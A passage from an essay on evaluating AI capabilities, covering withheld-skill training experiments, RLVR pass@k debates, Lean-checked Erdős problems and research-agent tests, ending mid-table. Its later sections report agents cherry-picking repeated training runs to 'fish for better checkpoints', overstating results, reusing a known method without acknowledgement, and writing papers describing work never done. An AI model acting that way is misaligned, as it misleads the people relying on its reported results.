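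The researchers later restored the signal and counted how many moves of further training each model needed before it gave 60% of its probability to legal replies. Starting from their most advanced saved copies, the models needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the moves that a model of the same size needs when trained from random weights.

When training restarts, the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, must rebuild its running averages. This took 50 steps on data that contained none of the withheld replies. Including those steps raises the range to 3.1–7.5%. The lower range, which excludes them, measures how much data about the skill the model needed, and the higher range measures how much training it needed in total.

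Both ranges amount to more than "a few examples". A model with 64 million parameters needed somewhat over 100 million moves when trained from scratch, so at that size 0.10–0.78% is roughly 8,000 to 60,000 moves made in reply to check. A grid puzzle, by comparison, offers about three examples.

### A scrambled rule of equal difficulty

Marosi and Antal tested whether a trained network simply learns anything faster than an untrained one. They created a scrambled rule by replacing every correct reply to check with a different move, using a fixed scheme. Networks starting from random weights needed the same amount of data, to within 6%, to learn the true rule and the scrambled one, so neither is harder in itself. The same trained models needed 2.4–16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the true one.

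Without the scrambled rule as a control, general readiness to learn could have fully explained why the models needed so little data to learn the true rule. In the smallest models, at their most advanced stage, the true rule took under 1% of the data needed to learn from scratch. The scrambled rule took 11–13 times as much data as the true rule, or roughly a tenth of the from-scratch amount at most. General readiness therefore explains part of the result, since chess training made the models quicker at learning either rule, but it helped much more with the rule that belongs to chess.

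The ratio may overstate how much the related material helped, because the scrambled labels contradict what the model had learned from ordinary moves, and unlearning that also takes data.

### What the models had already learned

Before the training signal returned, a model of 64 million parameters put about half its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. Its top choice among the legal replies still matched the player's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% by chance. The first million moves of restored training shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check but left its ranking of the legal replies unchanged, which suggests that it had mostly needed to learn when its existing knowledge applied.

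The model's training games still contained thousands of replies to check, even though training did not correct the model on them, so Marosi and Antal trained other models on games in which no check ever occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models. A stricter test used pairs of positions in which one piece has the same two moves, but the move that is legal in one position is illegal in the other. The best model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for normally trained models.

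The researchers also removed a varying share of the signal instead of all of it. If training keeps a fraction $f$ of the replies to check, the odds of a legal reply in a given position, for models at the same stage of general progress, are approximately

$$\text{odds}(f) = f\cdot\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot\text{odds}(0)$$

Suppose the odds of a legal reply are 9 to 1 after training on all the replies and 1 to 2 after training on none of them. If a tenth of the replies are kept, the formula predicts odds of $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.35$, or a 57% chance of a legal reply. A third of those odds come from the rest of the chess data. The formula predicted the chess results closely without any fitted parameter, but it was much less accurate for several skills in other domains.

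As the models improved at chess overall, those that had not been taught the skill fell further behind, with their odds dropping from about 13% of a normal model's to about 1.4%. Over the same period, learning the skill from restored data took less training. A performance gap can therefore widen even as it becomes easier to close.

A model that learns quickly from new examples may have an efficient learning procedure, or it may have trained earlier on closely related material, which makes its learning curve hard to interpret. The chess models all used the same learning procedure, but the amount of data they needed varied enormously with what they had already learned. In Chollet's terms, the models that needed less data had much of the solution among their priors.

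### Why the starting score can mislead

A model's baseline performance, before it sees any examples, doesn't show how close it is to learning the skill. Marosi and Antal also trained models on written codes for molecules, in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never received feedback on those digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. After two training steps with that feedback restored, the probability was 0.36.

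Among 207 runs that began near the lowest possible score, the starting score predicted which of two runs in the same domain would learn with less data only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The performance of a normally trained model on the skill, at the same stage of general progress, predicted this correctly 85% of the time. In chess, if the normally trained model gives 80% of its probability to legal replies instead of 60%, the model trained without the skill learns it with about a tenth of the data. An outsider can't make this prediction for a commercial model, because it requires a second model trained with the skill included.

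Earlier exposure has a similar effect. Chess models whose training data included 3% of the replies to check later needed a quarter as much training as models whose data included none. Models that had learned the skill and then lost it, through deliberate unlearning or lack of practice, had an even larger advantage. Models never taught the skill needed 5–20 times as much data to make the same progress from the same starting performance, so quick improvement on a supposedly new task can be relearning.

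### One kind of check did not prepare for another

Marosi and Antal found that teaching a small chess model to answer checks by a knight did not help it answer checks that had to be blocked. They took a model trained on games without checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks. A knight's check cannot be blocked, so the player must capture the knight or move the king. On new knight checks, the model's probability of a legal reply rose from 57% to 90%. Where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, the same drop as after training on an equal number of ordinary moves. Training the model directly on blocking raised it to 89%.

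Each type of practice had only one run, and the blocking test had 92 positions, but the difference is large. Someone who tested only knight checks would have concluded that the model had learned to respond to check in general.

### Facts and a programming language at larger scale

The largest models in the study have 7 billion parameters and trained on web text. For two of them, the researchers withheld feedback on the capitals of countries. Starting from their final saved copies, these models reached a modest target (20% probability on the right capital) with 1.8% and 1.1% of the data needed when starting from random weights. Starting from the three earliest copies, they never reached it. A scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as much data to learn as the true list when starting from the final copy, but only 1.3 times as much when starting from random weights. The web text had presumably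 prepared the model only for the true pairs.

Another 7-billion-parameter model was trained on data from which a filter had removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered data. When the documents were restored, it closed half the gap after reading 2.1% as much Rust text as the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Including the Rust text that had passed through the filter raises that figure to 28%. This is a single run, but it shows that a small leak can make a model seem to learn from far less data than it actually used.

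### More examples of a rule, or more rules

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on grid puzzles from programs that can each generate endless puzzles with one underlying rule. They varied the depth and breadth of the training data, rather than withholding a skill as the chess experiments did. Depth is the number of training puzzles per rule, which they varied from 10 to 100 with 200 rules. Breadth is the number of rules, which they varied from 60 to 193 with 50 puzzles per rule.

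Training on more puzzles per rule did not help evenly. Rules that were hard for a model with 10 puzzles often stayed hard with 100, and performance on some rules got worse. Training on more rules raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 39.3% to 51.6%. The test used new puzzles from 50 rules that were in every training set, so the gain shows that training on other rules helped with familiar ones. The gain may also come from the increase in total training puzzles, from 3,000 to 9,650.

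Performance fell sharply when the tests moved away from the training puzzles.

| Training and test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rules, new puzzles | 54.4% | 32.8% | 21.1% |
| Original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, best result at any stage | 3.5% | 2.75% | 2.0% |
| Trained and tested on small grids | 68.5% | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Trained on small grids, tested on large ones | 24.3% | 12.7% | 5.9% |

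Novelty alone doesn't explain the drop to 3.5%, because the original puzzles are also harder. The ARC-AGI-1 figures are, if anything, too high, since Nishat and colleagues picked the highest score after seeing all of them. The change in grid size is a cleaner comparison because the rules stay the same. A person who has learned to keep the largest shape on a 10-by-10 grid can do it on a 25-by-25 grid. But these models read a grid as a long string of symbols, so a larger grid means a much longer input, and their scores may fall because they have trouble with the length rather than because they forget the rule.

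Some models recovered when the answer format changed. The second model's score rose from 33.7% to 59.0% when it was asked to write a program expressing the rule instead of drawing the answer. A model with a low score may therefore still be able to express the rule in another form.

The most informative test would use rules absent from training but similar in difficulty to the familiar ones. The researchers' design allows the rules to be split this way, but they did not report results for such a split. Their study therefore provides considerable evidence about how narrow practice can be, but little about whether broader practice helps a model learn a new rule.

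### One attempt and many attempts

With RLVR, the usual dispute is whether the training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. A score from a single attempt cannot distinguish the two. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts, known as pass@$k$, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test before training. After training, it has a 70% chance of solving six in ten of the problems and no chance of solving the rest.

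| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

Training made the model 21 times as likely to succeed on one attempt, but also made it unable to solve 40% of the problems. The formula has to be applied to each problem separately before averaging, because applying it to the trained model's average of 42% would wrongly give almost 100% for 256 attempts.

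### The 2025 dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at problems in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. The table shows one training run of 450 steps on 2,000 competition problems.

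| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New, from the same collection | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500, a separate test | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

On the 821 new problems, the trained model solved about 43 fewer than its base model within 256 attempts. On a 30-problem competition exam, the same base model solved 23 problems. A version that another team had trained with RLVR solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained version solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently and does not give it new ones.

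Lucky guesses could undermine this conclusion. Answers on that exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in grade-school mathematics and for 5 of 6 on the exam, though the exam sample is small. The overall pattern was the same for code, where a program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck.

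A model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model solved more problems than its base, however many attempts each was allowed, so the same base could gain abilities when new material came from outside. The claim that RLVR narrows what a model can solve describes long training runs better than short ones. The narrowing grew with training, and in a shorter comparison of six RLVR algorithms, three finished at or slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the new problems.

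Even if the base model could already produce every solution, the training was useful because someone who asks a question once now gets the right answer 28% of the time instead of 10%, without needing a program to pick out the good attempts. But the result is a reason not to infer that a model has learned a new skill from a jump in single-attempt scores alone.

### Gains that losses conceal

An overall pass@256 score combines the problems a model has learned to solve with those it can no longer solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separates the two by tracking the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, in both a validation set and a separate benchmark, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256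 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The first of these findings may be partly due to luck. A problem that the base model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of being solved in another 256 without any further training. Running the base model again would show how many of the newly solved problems can be explained this way. The rise in the overall score is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on selecting problems that the base model happened to fail.

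*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers report how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, because a higher average score can hide these losses. Its evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. Training order may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) grades problems by how often the model solves them over many attempts, and claims that suitable training takes a model beyond what its base model could do. The star-graph experiment described earlier is consistent with this claim, since practice on related graphs that the model could sometimes solve led to success on graphs it had never solved.

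Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. In a toy version where they controlled all the training, a network first learned to recognise handwritten digits from an unbalanced set, where the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. It then practised with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one. Practice on common digits reduced pass@$k$, while practice on rare ones raised it at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights showed no such decline.

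By this account, RLVR on hard problems can expand what a model solves, but forgetting cancels the gain in a field the model already knows well. In an unfamiliar field, the model has little to forget. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where training on a mix of problems mostly improved results on the easy ones. The explanation is plausible, but the digit experiment is a weak model of reasoning. With ten labels, random guessing succeeds at least once in 50 attempts 99.5% of the time, so a fall in pass@$k$ there means that the network has stopped producing some labels, not necessarily that it has lost a method for solving anything.

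*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) finds that training changed the models' final choice of output but left their internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. For arithmetic, which the base models could already do, this supports the view that RLVR makes existing skills more reliable rather than adding new ones. Taken together, the experiments make it hard to defend the claim that RLVR never adds an ability, but they also show that most of the typical gain in single-attempt accuracy comes from problems the base model could already sometimes solve.

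### From checked tasks to tasks without a checker

A model might also apply what it learned in mathematics to tasks that no program can grade. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training copies of one base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each. They varied the prompts and the type of reward separately. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, which scores a whole response according to what people tend to prefer. The last two columns show how often another language model judged the trained model's open-ended answers to be better than a reference model's.

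| Training | MATH500 | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with an answer checker improved everything in the table, including code, which was almost absent from the prompts. Its gain on Arena-Hard was 71% as large as the gain from training on conversation, and its gain on AlpacaEval was 45% as large. Transfer from verifiable training was therefore quite large in this setting, though the score on a set of graduate-level science questions stayed at 43.4%.

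Much of the gain in conversation scores may reflect better use of what the model already knew. A base model often fails to answer as an assistant would, so its starting score of 4.3% probably understates its knowledge. Not every kind of extra training would have fixed this, because training the model to imitate worked mathematics solutions left its conversation scores almost unchanged.

Training on more questions with checkable answers did not close the remaining gap. Another team's model, trained with an answer checker on 230,000 questions from many fields, scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues infer that a checker of final answers does not reward the qualities that these tests measure. Their evidence has a weakness, since a reward model and a language-model judge may both favor answers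 that people would not.

In a forum comment, Pfau guesses that training on a neighbouring verifiable task takes 3–10 times as much data as training on the target task itself. His example is using olympiad problems to improve at comparing the clarity of two proofs, so by his guess 1,000 proof comparisons would be worth 3,000 to 10,000 olympiad problems. He gives no measurement, and adds that the factor would not really be constant, because repeated practice in a narrow field brings diminishing returns. No fixed multiplier fits the conversation results either, if 46 times as many verifiable questions bring no further gain. But judging proofs is much closer to solving olympiad problems than conversation is, so the guess may still be reasonable for his example.

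### From small models to the largest ones

These results may not hold for frontier systems. The withheld-skill experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and their trends with size are mixed. Among models of up to 431 million parameters, the training needed to learn a skill, given equal preparation, roughly halved with each tenfold increase in size. When whole subjects were removed from web text, Marosi and Antal found no trend between 20 and 300 million parameters. Extending either pattern to models hundreds of times larger would be speculation.

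The RLVR results have similar limits. Yue and colleagues studied runs of a few hundred steps in which a model answered once and received a reward. They left open whether a model could surpass its base model with much longer training, or with training in which it acts repeatedly and learns from the consequences. Commercial developers can afford both. An outsider would need the model from before the final stage of training to repeat the comparison on their systems, and companies seldom release it.

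Disclosure of training data matters even more for claims about transfer. Toner notes that researchers have no principled way to predict how far gains on one task will carry over to another. They have to measure it, which requires knowing what tasks were left out of training, and for the largest systems only the developers know this.

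## When a task is new but verifiable, or familiar but hard to verify

A system may fail at original research because the problem is new to it or because it gets no feedback when it makes a mistake. Test results seldom show which, because new tasks also tend to be hard to verify. Developers train systems on whatever a program can check, so those tasks become familiar, while systems get less practice on tasks that only a person can judge. To find out which property matters, an evaluator needs to test both new and familiar tasks, including some of each that are easy to verify and some that are hard.

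| | Verifiable | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A competition mathematics problem with an answer key | A common type of legal memo, which a lawyer has to read |
| **New** | An open mathematical problem stated for a proof checker | Choosing and carrying out an original research project |

"Verifiable" here refers to the examiner's check, which the system may or may not be able to run while it works.

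Most benchmarks use familiar kinds of problems and grade them by program, so a high score could come from either the familiarity or the automatic grading. The ARC-AGI games are new and verifiable, so an evaluator can compare them with familiar verifiable tasks to estimate how much novelty lowers performance. That estimate applies only to tasks with an automatic checker, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for work that people have to judge.

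### Open problems with a proof checker

Thomas Bloom's website catalogues 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 of these problems, which Bloom chose as important and difficult. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68, so no model could have memorised one.

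The benchmark uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the ones before. A model has to write a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation, so it can succeed even if the conjecture is false. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of mathematics papers.

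Of the five models tested, four solved no problems, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied software. These attempts don't count towards the score, but they brought its total to five solved problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
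| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Including the failed attempts makes each solution much more expensive. Astra's benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so those attempts would have failed under the benchmark's cap.

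The table also shows that success depended far more on the problem than on luck. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five problems and in none of 172 attempts on the rest. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, the chance of succeeding in all six attempts on problem 74 would be about one in seven million. Repeating attempts of the same size would therefore probably solve few of the remaining problems.

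Other people's results soon surpassed this one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. These solutions will eventually enter training data, so Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved at the models' training cutoffs.

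### What a checked proof leaves unchecked

OpenAI had already announced ten results in August 2026 with Lean proofs attached. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted at the time that none had been peer reviewed, and that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. Confirming that match can be the hard part. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but only four of the problems were unambiguously solved. In one of the others, "density" had several possible meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and the conjecture is still open under a third.

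The FrontierMath benchmark compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy and rebuilds the whole proof from scratch, because otherwise a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Bloom also reviewed the 18 statements that an automated process had translated into Lean.

Lean cannot detect whether a solution was already published. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but later withdrew the claim. A correct proof also does not show how many other problems the developer tried. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many there were or what they cost. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly complained that developers in the field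 announce their successes but not their failures. FrontierMath Erdős was designed to report how many problems were attempted as well as how many were solved.

An announced solution is also weak evidence that a new model is better than older ones unless the older ones are tested on the same problem. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that the success could have come from trying many open problems until the model solved one, and reports that a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The reproduction is a useful but imperfect control, because by then the mathematician knew that the conjecture was false, whereas for decades mathematicians had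 mostly tried to prove it.

### A new answer and a new kind of problem

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, but the methods needed to find it may be familiar. Bloom, who has criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, says many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous ones, including unit distance. His 68 problems were meant to require important new ideas, but he and Adamczewski concede that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to decide whether a solution contains an important new idea or only a small adjustment.

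Theoretical physics is a clearer case of new answers to a familiar kind of problem. Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected 50 small unpublished results that would each take a leading expert about a day to derive. The problems tested whether models could apply known methods, not whether they could make a fundamentally new discovery, according to the Russian report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). GPT-6-Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Turning off internet access barely changed the models' accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had absorbed much of the literature in training.

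Astra scored nearly perfectly here and 3% on the Erdős problems, although both sets are new in the same narrow sense: their answers were absent from the training data. The sets differ greatly in difficulty, but the contrast in scores is still a reason not to treat "unpublished" as a measure of novelty. A test of learning must require the system to learn something during the test, such as the rules of an unfamiliar game, and neither set was designed to do that.

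The physics test also shows that an answer key can be wrong. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), the team first scored Astra at nearly 90%. When the researchers then gave the model their own solutions to find out where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in those solutions. The correction was justified, but a review that starts from disagreements misses any problem where the model and the key made the same mistake.

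### How a verifier lets search replace learning

Suppose a system has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it can check its own answers perfectly, 3,000 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of finding a correct answer and knowing that it's correct. It doesn't need to improve between attempts. A person who solved the same problem in five attempts, learning from each mistake, would get the same score.

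This works only if the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and $f$ the fraction of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If it accepts every correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers will accept about ten wrong answers for each correct one, so only 9% of the accepted answers are correct. Raising that share to 99% requires a checker that accepts at most about one wrong answer in 100,000. Lean is that reliable, at least when checking a proof of the formal statement. A human or language model grader probably isn't, so generating many answers and keeping those the grader accepts mostly yields wrong answers.

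An evaluator can distinguish search from learning by tracking the success rate across successive attempts. If a system learns, its later attempts should be better than its early ones, and its performance should drop again when the evaluator erases its notes. If it only searches, the rate stays flat. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test of this kind, EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models improved with experience.

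Limiting the number of attempts is another way to reduce search. In WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test, models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on this test did not speed up when reasoning models arrived, although it did on other measures. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. That would fit the idea that part of the recent gain depends on many attempts and good tools, but the evidence comes from a single benchmark.

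The Erdős attempts also involved more than search. A single attempt could run for 15 hours, during which the model could test partial arguments in Lean, read papers and change direction. It may well have learned something about the problem in that time, but the final proof and the amount spent do not show how much.

### Familiar work that someone has to judge

Much professional work is familiar to models from training but can't be graded by a simple program. Evidence about how well models do such work is often only a testimonial. For example, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a manager at the legal software company Harvey, who said in OpenAI's own launch announcement that Astra approached legal work as a discerning lawyer would. He gave no score or comparison.

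The usual way to get a score is to use a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain. *Replica*, a benchmark from the London company Inherent, applies this to a familiar part of scientific work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes its 310 tasks, which are based on 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. The model receives a paper with one figure removed and has to reconstruct the experiment behind it. The source paper describes the method, and the model may have read it in training, so little about the task is new. But a correct-looking graph isn't enough, because the model could have drawn it without doing the experiment properly.

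Rubrics were soon used for training too, when Inherent trained an agent called Faraday by reinforcement learning, scoring its work on criteria written for each task. The criteria range from the quality of the experimental design to agreement with the original paper's conclusions, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. Faraday has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger model, GPT-5.5 Codex, which writes the code. In the company's own test, the pair scored higher than GPT-5.5 alone or Claude Opus 4.8.

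That could mean that Faraday has learned to plan experiments, as Inherent hopes, or that it has learned what the rubric rewards. A test with the same style of rubric cannot distinguish between these explanations. Independent scientists could do so by grading the experiments without seeing the rubric, provided they agreed with one another reasonably often.

#### How far graders agree

How often graders agree depends on what they are grading. PaperBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, required models to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and split the grading into more than 8,300 criteria, or over 400 per paper. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that an automated judge matched human graders 83% of the time. Breaking a large judgement into hundreds of small ones makes agreement easier, but it leaves out anything nobody listed as a criterion.

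A judge that agrees with human graders on 83% of criteria can still distort a comparison between systems. Suppose the human grades are correct and the judge errs on 17% of the criteria a system meets and 17% of those it doesn't. Two systems that meet 80% and 20% of the criteria would then score about 70% and 30%, which shrinks the gap between them by a third. Adding more criteria would make these scores more precise but would not bring them closer to the true ones.

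#### A ranking that verifiability does not predict

OpenAI's internal figures don't fit the idea that verifiability largely determines success on familiar work. If it did, agents should do best at writing code, which they can run and test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives estimated success rates for August to October 2026 of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

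Verifiability may matter despite these figures. The communication tasks may have been easier or their assessors more lenient, and the company made the estimates itself. Even so, the figures are a good reason to match tasks for difficulty before drawing conclusions from how they are checked.

### Research that nobody has published

Research judgement is the ability to choose a promising question, notice that an approach has failed and decide when a result is worth reporting. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested it with what they call a shadow evaluation. They took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, and gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing credits and web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question,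 then reviewed the agent's paper.

The reviewers rejected both papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, set up the computers, run hundreds of experiments and written complete papers without help. The reviewers complained about weak experimental design, unsupported conclusions and prose so full of qualifications that they could not tell what mattered. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

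The agents showed poor judgement, according to the logs described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's account of its own experiment. They proposed some directions that impressed the experts but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course, and neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget.

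The agents also had AI review tools, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Across ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's self-review never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the existing findings. They gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited its approval in their final reports. A lack of feedback therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since the agents received fairly good criticism but did not use it well.

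Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A fairer comparison would mix the agents' papers with human ones on the same questions and hide who wrote each one. The First Proof project did part of this in mathematics. Its organisers gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions, and 30 referees assessed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

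A larger test from Carnegie Mellon University had results similar to those of the shadow evaluations. Инк reports that nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open problems from specialists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the specialists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because they described work the system had not done. Extra time did not obviously help. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did badly, while Astra had a median of 1.3 hours and did best.

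Astra was also the judge, however. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but agreed with those on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Astra's first place is therefore less certain than the finding that all the systems fell short.

### Rediscovering a training method

Some research produces an easily measured result through steps that are hard to check. Owen and Bye (2026) describe one such case, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Agents had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model and beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had been trained too early to know about SDPO. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had no internet access.

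Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement by a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. The part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement at similar running times. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol could see. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, a practice that Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This can raise the reported score because training results vary at random. If an agent runs a useless method ten times, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. More search can therefore improve a noisy measurement without any real progress, whereas a Lean proof cannot pass by luck in this way.

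The agents fell far short partly because the score arrives only after an expensive run, so an agent has to choose which ideas to test without any check on that choice. Novelty was only part of the difficulty. Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 also tried the task with access to the paper's text. None matched the original result, so implementing a known idea was itself a serious obstacle.

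Agents do better when they only have to beat a baseline and each idea is quick to try. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposed training methods, ran them automatically and built new proposals on the best results. One of the methods it found scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for standard GRPO training. The improvement is real, but the GRPO baseline is an easier target than a published human innovation.

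The company Prime Intellect tried something similar with 153 autonomous runs at a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and knew a better method existed, since the latest claimed record was 2,600. Improvements came from work on the optimiser, such as limiting the size of updates, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

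Evaluators who want measurable outcomes can look for research problems that have them. Anthropic set teams of agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model has to train a more capable one. Success is the share of the gap closed between the weaker model's performance and what the stronger model achieves when trained on correct answers. The company notes that most alignment research has no such measure, so results on this problem may be weak evidence about the rest of the field.

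### A two-by-two test

None of these studies varies novelty and verifiability while holding everything else constant. A hypothetical test shows what such a study could reveal. An evaluator assembles four sets of tasks, one for each combination of new or familiar and easy or hard to verify, and adjusts them until skilled people succeed equally often and take equally long on all four. One AI system then attempts all the tasks.

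| | Verifiable | Judged | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
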